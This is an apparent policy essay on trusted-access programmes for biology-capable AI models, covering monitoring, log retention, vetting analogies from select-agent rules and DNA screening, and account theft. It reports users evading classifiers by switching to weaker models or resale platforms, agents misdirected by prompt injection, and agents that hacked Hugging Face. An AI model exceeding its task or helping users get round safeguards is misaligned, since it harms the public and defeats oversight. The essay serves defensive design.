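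Developers can respond to a flag without closing the account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn a user it suspects of a violation, or to slow, limit, suspend or end the user's access. Under the 2025 exemptions, Anthropic could also switch the real-time classifiers back on if it found possible misuse or use outside the exemption. The virology group would then get refusals again when it asked about failed cultures, but could still use the model for programming and writing. Because this penalty is much milder than suspension, a developer can use it on weaker evidence. Leong reports that Anthropic has also restricted some suspicious accounts outside its vetted programs to older, less capable models.

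A flag is most useful if it reaches someone at the institution who can interpret it. Suppose monitoring shows that one student has started asking about a second virus. The developer can see only the questions, but the university's named lead can find out whether the student has joined another project, whether a supervisor approved it and whether the laboratory holds the virus. Together they could resolve the flag in an afternoon, though either might fail to do so alone.

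OpenAI's addendum requires the university to report suspicions to OpenAI, but doesn't require OpenAI to tell the university what it has noticed. OpenAI may do so anyway, and its right to demand more information gives it an easy way to raise a concern. It also has good reasons to keep some flags from the institution, since the person who receives the warning might be the one under suspicion. A better rule might let each institution name two contacts in different departments, so that the developer could choose the one with no connection to the account.

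Monitoring also helps detect credential misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) points to cases where someone stole or misappropriated a business customer's credentials, and argues that this is hard to detect without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour.

### Who can read unpublished research

The records kept to protect the public also contain the group's unpublished work. Over a month, the professor and her colleagues might send the model a new viral sequence, results from failed experiments, a draft patent application and comments on a manuscript they are reviewing for a journal. A competitor who read these could save a year of effort. A university may also have promised confidentiality to a company that pays for part of the research.

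The concern is greater when the developer works in the same field. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that Anthropic has its own laboratory for physical experiments and plans to run early-stage drug programs in areas that established companies find financially unattractive. Anthropic has also bought the start-up Coefficient Bio for a reported $400 million or so in stock. A spokesperson said that the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. NTV's *Anthropic biyoloji laboratuvarı kurdu. Gerçek deneyler yapılacak* (2026) notes that drug companies may worry about information on their molecules and research programs ending up in rival work. This conflict of interest doesn't imply that any information has leaked, but it gives applicants a good reason to ask for a written commitment to keep the staff who review flagged conversations separate from the staff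 who develop drugs.

Automated monitoring means nobody has to read every conversation, but someone will probably have to look at the ones it flags. Anthropic does not specify on its Mythos page which employees may look at them, or whether the customer is told when they do. OpenAI's biology addendum has no section on retention or access to logs, so the university's main agreement would presumably govern both. The professor should ask each company how long it keeps flagged conversations, who can open them, whether it may train models on them and whether it shares them with a government.

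Anthropic plans to store the records in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls, through a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The system will run automated safety monitoring on the data there, so customers could combine monitoring with zero data retention, an arrangement in which Anthropic itself keeps no prompts or answers. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, including some in healthcare.

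This would remove the university's most obvious objection, since the vaccine data would stay on infrastructure it already trusts. But it might let administrators who control the storage read a student's half-formed ideas or a researcher's complaint about a colleague. Anthropic would also have to rely on the customer to keep complete records, which is a problem if the customer's own staff are under suspicion.

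The system was not yet available when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. Until it is, eligible members of Anthropic's security program who already have zero data retention can keep it when they use the new model. Anthropic mentions no similar arrangement for life scientists, so the virology group should expect 30-day retention. The professor could protect her work by leaving the strain's name, its sequence and the purpose of the experiment out of her questions. She would then get vaguer advice, and a monitor would have less evidence that the questions came from a vaccine project.

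## How well have identity checks worked elsewhere in biology?

No AI access program has published figures showing whether its vetting keeps dangerous people out. Two other systems have a longer record. The US government checks everyone who handles certain pathogens and toxins, and companies that make DNA to order check their customers.

### Background checks for work with dangerous pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program controls who in the United States may possess, use or transfer listed pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, including anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and ricin. An institution that wants to work with them must register its rooms, staff and planned work, and inspectors visit before it can receive any select agents.

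Each person also needs a security risk assessment, for which the FBI must search criminal, immigration and national-security databases, according to the statute as reproduced by FindLaw. The law bars "restricted persons", who include fugitives, people in the country illegally, unlawful drug users, anyone convicted of or indicted for a serious crime, and anyone a court has ruled mentally incompetent. The FBI also looks for people whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorist crimes, of involvement with a violent organisation or of working for a foreign power. Approval lasts three years.

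At the end of 2024, the latest year covered by an annual report, 8,902 people at 230 institutions had approval. During that year the program granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and turned away 18 people. Seven of them were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment and one had a disqualifying mental-health ruling. Four of the 18 appealed, and all lost. The number of people turned away each year had ranged from 10 to 30 since 2015.

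Refusals therefore make up about 0.4% of decisions, and honest scientists almost always pass. The effect on security is harder to judge. The 18 refusals are only part of it, because some people with a criminal record presumably never apply, and employers reject others before the FBI sees their names. But none of the 18 was refused over a suspected link to terrorism or a foreign power. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General inspected the FBI's part of the system and concluded that it had effective management controls and gave a clear standard for access. A clear standard has to rest on facts that a database can hold, which excludes an applicant's plan to misuse a pathogen. In the odds form used earlier, the approval ratio is close to 1 for any malicious applicant with a clean record.

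The program's safety record looks excellent, but it is weak evidence that the FBI check works. Institutions reported no thefts in 2024, and since 2003 the program has had no reports of illness among the general public from work in regulated laboratories. But deliberate misuse by laboratory staff was already extremely rare before 2003, so one would expect roughly the same record even if the check had no effect.

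### Bruce Ivins

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and another 17 fell ill. In February 2010 the Justice Department closed the case and concluded that Bruce Ivins had planned and carried out the attacks alone. Ivins was a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious-disease institute in Maryland, where he worked on anthrax vaccines. He had killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

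The scientific evidence in the case concerned a flask of spores in Ivins's care. *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (Harvard National Security Journal, 2010) quotes the government's statement that by 2007 investigators had "conclusively determined" that the anthrax in the letters came from a single batch that Ivins had created and maintained. But a 2011 review by the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found the genetic evidence consistent with a link to the flask and concluded that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The FBI and the Justice Department replied that they had never relied on science alone, and that the investigation as a whole pointed to Ivins.

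The rest of the evidence in that investigation was circumstantial. The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Documents* lists exhibits that include a page from Ivins's laboratory notebook and a chart of the hours he spent in the laboratory at night. Investigators had pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, for years before settling on Ivins, and the Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) explains why they eliminated him. They had trouble telling a guilty insider from an innocent one even with search warrants and interviews, in the largest investigation of a biological attack in US history.

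If the Justice Department was right about Ivins, the attacker had every credential an access program could require: a doctorate, a government employer, decades of relevant work and a plainly beneficial purpose. A panel of behavioural experts, led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff, later studied his psychiatric records with a court's permission. It found that he had a long history of mental illness and behaviour that should have kept him from getting a security clearance. The Army could have found the warning signs in his medical records if it had looked.

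The FBI check began in 2003, after the letters were sent, so the attacks were not a failure of that check. But Ivins was still working at the institute when it began, and he presumably passed, because he had no conviction and outpatient treatment is not a court ruling. His doctors and colleagues had the information that the panel considered disqualifying, but it was not in any criminal database.

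Since 2012, federal rules meant to uncover this kind of information have applied to Tier 1 agents, which carry the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. Institutions must assess whether each person is suitable before giving them access and keep assessing them afterwards. Staff must report their own problems and worrying behaviour by colleagues. In 2024 the requirement applied at 119 of the 230 institutions. The annual report counts the people the FBI turned away but not those whom institutions judged unsuitable, so outsiders cannot tell how often the extra check changes a decision.

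Such vetting also has limits, because the panel already knew whom it was looking for. If a careful reviewer found comparable warning signs in, say, 1% of the 8,902 approved people, that would be 89 people, and in most years probably none of them would be planning an attack. Barring all 89 would end the careers of many honest scientists. It might also discourage scientists from seeking treatment, which would make everyone less safe. The rules sensibly require judgement rather than automatic exclusion, but that judgement depends on colleagues being willing to report concerns about someone they like.

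### Trained biologists in Aum Shinrikyo

Ivins was a lone insider in a legitimate institution. In the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo, the leadership itself wanted weapons and recruited scientists to make them. Seiichi Endo, who had studied virology as a graduate student at Kyoto University, led its biological program. The group tried several times in the early 1990s to attack people with biological agents but is not known to have killed anyone that way. It then turned to chemical weapons, and in 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing at least 13 people.

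Checks on individuals would have done little here. Endo's education was real. Members of the group had murdered a lawyer and his family in 1989, but the police did not establish this until 1995, so a search of criminal records in 1993 would not have shown the murders. A check on the organisation would have been more likely to work, since a religious movement has no obvious reason to study pathogens. Reviewers applying OpenAI's rule that the research must fit the institution's mission would at least have had cause to ask about this, unless the group had applied through a company set up for the purpose.

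The failure of Endo's program is also relevant to how much vetting matters. *Aum Shinrikyo*, a 2011 study by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues that drew on interviews with former members, describes a group that had money, time and educated staff but still could not make its biological weapons work. A degree in a related field did not give the group the practical knowledge it needed, but a capable model might now supply some of it.

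### Customer screening by DNA suppliers

Laboratories can order genes online from companies that assemble the DNA chemically, and some of those genes come from dangerous organisms. In 2002, scientists showed that they could make poliovirus by chemical synthesis. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts how private organisations took the first steps to prevent misuse. By the mid-2000s, companies could use screening software voluntarily.

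Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, describes the usual procedure in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The supplier compares the order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match that could be dangerous, it investigates the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Most customers never face detailed questions because their orders don't trigger an investigation.

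Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have agreed on a common screening procedure, but Gammack calls this largely an honour system. Screening costs money and delays some orders, so a supplier that skips it may win the customer. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* adds that some suppliers do not take part, and that about 34% of the world's suppliers are in China, where US rules do not directly apply.

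The US government used its research funding to put pressure on suppliers. In April 2024 the White House published a framework under which scientists with federal life-sciences funding could buy synthetic DNA, or machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed certain rules and attested that they did. A forum summary, *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, lists the main rules: screen customers and sequences, report suspicious orders to the FBI, keep records and protect information. Suppliers' duties began on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*.

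Nine days later, an executive order on biological research directed agencies to revise or replace the framework (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). The replacement was 15 months late, and suppliers meanwhile had to plan around rules that might change at any time. At the start of October 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that suppliers would soon have to look for sequences with a dangerous function, even if these did not resemble a known threat, and that the promised guidance on how to do so had still not appeared.

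The new policy came out on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it differs from the old one. Suppliers must be certified, verify their customers, use screening software tested by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and keep records for at least eight years. Flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI. Scientists who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal grants for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

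It does not cover private buyers, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend the duty. The Senate version, introduced in January 2026, would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen both orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter calling for such a law, whose signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA. Industries that ask for regulation usually have commercial reasons too, and Gammack openly says he wants his competitors to bear the same costs.

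In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects US rules to have some effect abroad, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to comply. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are pursuing their own initiatives.

Specialists have welcomed the November policy but do not treat it as a solution. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that synthetic DNA is only one route to a dangerous pathogen. The biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio strongly supports screening, but its *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) says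 that technical advances have made the usual form of screening insufficient by itself.

### What happens when someone tests the suppliers

In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter bought part of the smallpox genome by post, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. This was a single order, placed before the US government had issued any guidance, so it is weak evidence about suppliers today.

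A much larger test in 2023 gave a worse result. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered material connected with a historical pandemic virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 filled the orders. The researchers were trying to get past the screening, so the figure shows how suppliers handled a skilled and determined customer rather than an ordinary suspicious one. The result also suggests that a signed promise to screen is weak evidence that screening works, since many suppliers had by then adopted the industry's common procedure.

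Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 also indicate how far the industry still has to go. Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want published information to be uncertain enough that a malicious buyer cannot work out which suppliers are lax. This is reasonable, but it also prevents honest customers and the public from finding out.

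### What the rules have cost research

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez, Veloso and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known study of the select agent rules. It counts publications on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus before and after the rules took effect, and uses *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the rules, as a comparison.

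After 2002, the field published more papers each year, more scientists wrote them, and more organisations worked together. The researchers who studied this had expected the field to shrink or become concentrated in a few large institutions, but found neither. However, authors left the field faster than they did in *Klebsiella* research, and each paper took roughly two to five times as much US funding as before.

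The rules probably do not explain all of that increase. The government spent heavily on biodefence after the anthrax letters, and a sudden rise in funding often pays for buildings and equipment before it produces papers. The new money may also have hidden the loss of any scientists whom the rules drove away, by attracting others to replace them. The study shows that a well-funded field can grow under strict controls. It offers less reassurance about a field without new money, or about a small laboratory that cannot afford someone to handle the paperwork.

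More recent administrative figures are consistent with a real burden, although they do not measure it. At the start of 2024, the program was still reviewing two applications for registration from 2019, one of which it approved later in 2024. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 institutions gave up their registration. The three that did so in 2024 said they no longer needed select agents, but the effort of staying registered may also have contributed to their decision.

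Doubtful orders are the expensive part of screening for DNA suppliers. Gronvall explains in WNYC's *As Made-To-Order DNA Gets Cheaper, Keeping It Out Of The Wrong Hands* that software can handle most screening, but a highly paid employee has to work out what a near match is and whether the customer may have it. That employee's time isn't getting cheaper, so as the price of DNA falls, the review becomes more expensive relative to the order. AI developers face a more severe version of this problem, because a conversation with a model costs far less than a gene, while an expert's time costs the same.

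### What carries over to AI access

Laboratories can count and lock up a pathogen. In 2024, the select agent program received nine reports of lost agents. One institution found the missing material, and the other eight cases were errors in the records. Institutions could investigate these reports only because they had inventories to compare with their freezers. This control is imperfect because living organisms multiply, but nothing like it exists for a model's answers. An institution that leaves the select agent program must document that it destroyed its stocks or transferred them to another registered institution, whereas an AI developer cannot take back the answers that a departing scientist has already read.

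DNA suppliers have time to check their customers, which model developers mostly lack. A supplier can hold an order for several days while it calls the customer's institution, and the customer loses little. Users expect a model to answer within seconds. A developer could still delay a few of the riskiest answers until a person had reviewed them, and a day's wait seems tolerable for an experiment that will take months.

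Using an AI model leaves a fuller record than working in a laboratory. The evidence about Ivins included the hours he spent in the laboratory, but nobody had a record of what he did there at night. An AI developer has a log of every question and answer, with the time and the account. The log doesn't cover bench work or questions asked elsewhere, and it identifies the account but not the person typing. Even so, investigators would have learned far more about Ivins's intentions from his complete conversations with a model than from a notebook page.

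That advantage lasts only as long as the records are kept. DNA suppliers will have to keep theirs for at least eight years, compared with Anthropic's default of 30 days for Mythos. Investigators took until 2007 to trace the anthrax used in the 2001 attacks to a flask. After a similar attack involving a model, most of the useful logs could be gone before anyone knew a crime had been committed. A developer might keep a much smaller record for eight years instead of full conversations, showing, for example, who had access, what work they were approved to do, and which categories of flag their accounts had raised.

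Keeping approved scopes up to date also takes work. In 2024 the select agent program approved 126 new work objectives and 551 changes to existing ones, or about three for each registered institution. An AI program with equally precise scopes should expect requests at a similar rate.

A government could run the FBI's search on AI applicants and return a yes or no, but judging by the 18 refusals in 2024, this would exclude few people. It would also work poorly for applicants from countries whose records the US government cannot search. The suitability rules for Tier 1 agents seem a more useful model because they draw on people who see the scientist every day, and insider risk in AI programs will depend heavily on what those people notice.

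DNA screening offers a way to measure how well these safeguards work. NIST is to test DNA suppliers by trying to get past their checks, instead of accepting their word. AI developers need such tests just as much, because they rarely meet a genuine attacker. An outside body could submit fictitious applications and, with an institution's consent, place suspicious conversations in approved accounts. It could then publish the share that the developer caught and keep the methods secret.

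## How could an insider or a stolen account misuse approved access?

Developers approve a particular person, at a particular organisation, for a stated purpose. Misuse becomes possible when any of these details is false from the start or changes later. An approved scientist may want to cause harm, while a well-meaning one may gradually move into work the developer never approved. An outsider may steal, borrow or buy an account, and an organisation may lie about what it is.

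| Case | Check that fails | What could reveal it | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved scientist with harmful intent | Identity and affiliation, which are genuine but do not show intent | Colleagues' concerns; questions that do not fit the project | Refusals that apply to everyone; a narrow approved scope |
| Approved scientist who drifts outside the scope | The original approval, which no longer describes the work | Comparing requests with the scope; renewal | Filters switched back on until someone reviews the new work |
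| Outsider using a stolen, shared or resold account | The log-in, which does not prove who is typing | A change in subject, working hours, device or volume | Fast closure of the account; few permissions on each one |
| Organisation that misrepresents itself | The check on the institution | Ownership, funding and publications; patterns across its accounts | Suspending the whole organisation; warning other developers |

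### Approved scientists

Besides her training, an insider may have the organism and the equipment in the building where she works, and her job gives her a plausible reason to ask almost any question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous project from 0.01% to 0.1%, and an insider's from 10% to 15%. Although the novice's chance grows tenfold, it rises by only 0.09 percentage points, compared with 5 for the insider. Helping one insider therefore adds as much risk as helping more than 50 novices.

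Skilled people may also need less help. If the insider's chance without the model was already 14.9%, the model added almost nothing, and refusing her would have prevented very little. A specialist working in her own field probably gains little from the model beyond some saved time. The model might help her more with questions from another field, but those also differ most from her usual ones, so a narrow approved scope would make them easier to notice.

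Drift is probably the most common of the four cases, because research often changes direction. A group with an unexpected result may follow it for months before anyone remembers to report the change. Most drift is harmless, but the alarms it triggers make a malicious insider's harder to notice. If 100 honest scientists and one malicious one work outside their approved scopes in a year, reviewers see 101 similar alarms and may treat them all as late paperwork. If a quick amendment form leads 90 of the honest scientists to declare the change first, only 11 alarms remain. Making scopes easier to amend can therefore improve security.

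### Stolen, shared and resold accounts

Vetting has no direct effect on a thief, because he doesn't apply for access. He needs only a password, an API key (a code that lets software use the service at the owner's expense) or a session token, which keeps a user logged in. *ChatGPT стал корпоративной утечкой* (Antipov, 2026) reports that log-ins for AI services turned up in malware records from about 80,000 organisations. *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert* (Chavanne, 2026) reports that the identity company Okta found thousands of working session tokens and several dozen API keys in a smaller sample, from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. Some of the tokens were for general accounts with companies such as Google and Microsoft, so the total overstates the number of AI accounts at risk.

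Other criminals resell this access. Google's threat analysts found discounts of up to 97%, according to IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), which relays the *Financial Times*. Some sellers promise a replacement if the developer bans the first account. The resale services that outsiders have measured are fairly small. Okta saw 881 users on one and estimated nearly 970 on another, according to the security news site The Hacker News. The operators of these services can read every prompt, so a customer with a dangerous project would reveal it to a stranger who might sell the information.

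Most people who steal AI accounts or buy stolen ones seem to want cheap computing. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes criminals who run automated hacking software on stolen keys and leave the owners with the bill. Jagran's *अब डेटा नहीं, AI की चाबी चुरा रहे साइबर अपराधी* adds disguise as a motive, since a stolen account makes the thief's activity look like a legitimate customer's. For biology, the disguise matters more than the free computing, because an approved account also comes with looser filters and a professional's reputation.

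Known cases may overrepresent careless thieves. In one case, which Jagran reports from the security company CrowdStrike, attackers sent about 200,000 requests through a company's AI access in the first two minutes. Someone who wanted help with a pathogen might send a few dozen in a week, fewer than the account's real owner does. Even conspicuous misuse can continue for weeks. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes an attacker who used one stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. If a serious biological project takes weeks or months, three weeks could cover a useful part of it.

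### How the risk grows with the number of accounts

Let p be the chance that someone compromises a given account in a year, and n the number of approved accounts. If the accounts are independent, the chance that all of them stay safe is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one compromise is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

There seems to be no public estimate of the yearly chance that an approved biology account is compromised. With an invented value of 0.1%, a programme with 200 accounts has about an 18% chance of at least one compromise a year and averages 0.2 compromised accounts a year. The chance passes 50% at about 700 accounts. With 10,000 accounts, it is almost a certainty, and the average is 10 a year. A developer that has had no compromised accounts in a small pilot should therefore expect some after a large expansion, even if each account is as secure as before.

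Real accounts are not independent, because colleagues often share a log-in system. Suppose ten institutions hold 20 of the 200 accounts each, and each institution has a 0.1% annual chance of a break-in that exposes all of its accounts. The chance of at least one compromise falls to about 1% a year, but any break-in exposes 20 accounts. The average number of compromised accounts is still 0.2 a year.

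The formula also leaves out detection, so it counts a theft noticed in ten minutes the same as one that lasts for weeks. Ten compromised accounts, each misused for three weeks, would give intruders a total of 210 days of access. If the developer closed each account after one day, the total would fall by 95% to 10 days, even though the number of thefts would be the same.

Finally, a compromise matters much less if the thief has no interest in biology. If only one compromised account in 1,000 reaches someone who wants dangerous help, the relevant p is one in a million, and the yearly chance across 10,000 accounts falls from near certainty to about 1%. Resale makes this less reassuring, because a thief with no interest in biology could still sell to someone who wants dangerous help, and an approved account might attract such a buyer.

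### False accounts and false organisations

In the largest documented abuse of AI accounts, operators use fake accounts to copy a model by training another model on its answers. Anthropic attributes the biggest campaign to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. At the campaign's peak, they sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, and Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. Anthropic also says that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts. These are Anthropic's findings about its competitors, and outsiders can't check the attributions.

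All of the copying campaigns targeted models that anyone can use. Anthropic has seen no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or its predecessor Mythos Preview, which are closed to the public. Vetting may well have kept fake accounts out. But copying a model takes thousands of accounts and millions of answers, more than a small access programme could supply without somebody noticing. A biological project might need only one account, so the absence of mass copying is weak evidence about whether a single false application would succeed.

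Anthropic's report also describes false claims by organisations, although none concerned a biology programme. A user working on an anti-torpedo weapon claimed to represent a US defence manufacturer, but Anthropic concluded that the user was linked to a Chinese one. Anthropic also says that the AI company MiniMax ran a resale service through a shell company with no obvious connection to its owner. A reviewer who checked only that an applicant's company existed could miss deceptions like these. Years of publications, a known funder and clear ownership are harder to invent, but an honest new company also lacks some of them.

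An organisation can also deceive its own staff. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If such an organisation applied today, its scientists would pass identity checks and could honestly describe their projects. Monitoring each scientist separately might reveal nothing wrong, because the programme's purpose would be visible only to someone who compared projects across the institution. The institution's insider-risk lead would not help, because that person would answer to the people running the programme.

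### The five biology cases that Anthropic disclosed

The September report describes five cases of biological research that Anthropic thought could support weapons development. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* stresses that the users were working scientists and that Anthropic did not claim they intended harm. Anthropic also does not describe any of them as approved users of a trusted access programme. They had bypassed the controls that block people in regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude.

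The first case was the chikungunya grant application described earlier, which presented the researchers as civilians although the work was planned for a military institute. Investigators found that the request came through a resale platform serving dozens of life scientists. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days and later used new identities. The platform also began sending biology questions to other developers' more permissive models.

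In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers blocked the most dangerous content on the stronger models, so the researcher used older and weaker ones. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited help, mostly with data analysis and planning. Labels on the data suggested that the group probably had samples of the virus, a practical advantage insiders have over novices.

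The third account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers. One of them used Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifier allowed it because the work aimed to weaken a virus. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, mainly for medical purposes. Anthropic banned those accounts for evading its regional restrictions (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*). The classifier had let through most of the work in these three cases, so the biology alone would not have stopped it. Anthropic's grounds for acting came from information about the accounts.

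The 30-day review mentioned earlier covered activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts. Anthropic describes most of them as ordinary civilian science, a milder account than Báo Gia Lai's.

Scientists disagreed sharply about the five cases. Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;* reports that the virologist Kristian Andersen objected in *Science* that many of the experiments, perhaps all, were basic research that helps scientists understand how a virus causes disease. Wain-Hobson, also a virologist, argued in *Anthropic Park* that the only reason to do work like the chikungunya project today is to threaten or harm people. A developer that hired one of them to review flagged conversations would get very different decisions than if it hired the other.

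In *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson collects further reactions. Marc Eloit, retired from the Institut Pasteur, thought that scientists could have done everything in the cases without AI, but that AI put the methods within reach of more people. The biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz said it was impossible to tell whether the research had any connection to a state weapons programme. He would want to see the researchers' publications, funding and their institution's affiliations. Wain-Hobson replies that all five had tried to hide who they were, and that conscientious scientists would not do this.

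His reply is weaker than it looks, because a scientist in a region Anthropic does not serve has to conceal something to use Claude at all, whatever the research is for. Concealment shows that a person was willing to break the rules, which is a good reason to refuse trusted access, but it is poor evidence that the research is for a weapon. In the fifth case, the researcher also told Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports. That is more suspicious, although scientists also do this to protect unpublished results.

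Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer frontier biological capability is through trusted user programmes. It sells access through such a programme and has withheld the names that would let others test its account, so some doubt is reasonable. The cases support its narrower claim that a classifier can't determine intent in advanced dual-use work, but they give less support to the idea that vetting can. Real institutions apparently backed several of the users, and an access programme might have rejected them mainly because of their country. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) quotes Weber, a former US defence official, who wants such tools limited to trusted researchers and denied to those of Russia, China and North Korea. A rule based on country would exclude many honest scientists and would not affect an insider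 in a permitted country.

### Agents under a scientist's log-in

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using software and other tools. A scientist might ask one to analyse a set of sequences overnight. By morning it could have sent hundreds of requests under her log-in, although she wrote only the first instruction.

If a scientist's AI agent makes a request outside the approved scope, the log doesn't show who is responsible. The scientist may have asked for it, or the agent may have made it on its own while trying to finish the task. Text in a document the agent read may also have misdirected it, an attack called indirect prompt injection. A guilty scientist could therefore blame the agent, as an innocent one truthfully could, which makes a named account a weaker deterrent.

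Agents also make theft harder to notice, because a sudden jump in use is a good warning sign when people type their own questions but not when their agents work all night. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, similarly says in the IT之家 report that a company new to AI may think a surge in computing use is normal.

Some agents can operate biological design tools as well as answer questions. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that the combination may create capabilities that evaluators miss when they test the agent and the tool separately. Approval for a chatbot should therefore not automatically extend to an agent with such tools. An agent can also exceed its task without a malicious user. Business Standard mentions the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident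 did not involve biology, but an agent with a scientist's permissions could also overstep in a laboratory's systems.

It would be sensible to give each agent its own credentials, linked to the scientist's, that carry fewer permissions and expire when the task ends. The log could then distinguish the scientist's requests from the agent's, and the agent could stop for the scientist's approval before doing anything outside the project. OpenAI's biology terms have no separate provision for agents, and they make the customer liable for any prohibited use of the approved credentials.

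### Which counter-measures help

Strong authentication requires a second proof of identity at log-in, such as a physical security key. It is cheap and stops a thief who has only a password. But as Chavanne explains, a thief with a valid session token avoids the second check by taking over a session the scientist has already logged in to. Shorter sessions and a fresh identity check before the riskiest requests would help. Anthropic can already require proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale, and it bans those that fail. These measures don't stop an insider, because she can prove her identity when asked.

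Giving each person a separate account helps with more of the cases. If seven members of a laboratory share one log-in, a monitor sees their interests mixed together and can hardly tell when an eighth person starts using it. With separate accounts, a thief or a colleague whose interests have changed may depart from the account's usual pattern, and the developer can suspend one person without stopping the whole group. Any of the seven people sharing a password could lose it, so the risk of theft from a shared account is already higher than the formula gives when n is one. Raising n from one to seven therefore overstates the risk that separate accounts add.

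Revoking access quickly reduces the damage from a stolen account, provided that all access ends. Antipov warns that changing a password may not remove an intruder from a session that is already open, so the developer must also close sessions and cancel keys. Revocation should work better in an approved programme than it did against the resale platform, whose operator could open new accounts, because someone expelled from a vetted programme would need another institution to vouch for them. When the suspicion is weak, restoring the filters is still the better first step.

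Project-level grants may help the most, because they reduce what any account can do, whoever is using it. Suppose a programme has 10,000 accounts, but only 200 belong to scientists whose projects need the loosest filters. If the developer gives only those 200 the extra permission, the yearly chance that a thief gets it falls from near certainty to the 18% calculated earlier. If each project needs it for only three months of the year, the chance falls to about 5%. An insider with one of the 200 projects could still misuse the permission for questions close to her approved work. Scientists would also have to apply more often.

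## Which scientists are left out?

An extra application is a much larger task for a laboratory of five people than for a university with a research office. Many scientists cannot apply at all, because they live in an ineligible country or have no institution that could apply for them.

### Limits by country

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 for qualified customers in the United States, as Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Seven weeks later it opened the research preview to eligible organisations worldwide, according to Tarre's *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

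Foreign universities still have fewer ways to get access than American ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, laboratories at US universities can apply for free seats through the Rosalind Academic Plan. A laboratory in Nairobi or Manchester has no equivalent, so its university must hold an Enterprise or Business agreement with OpenAI and apply as an organisation.

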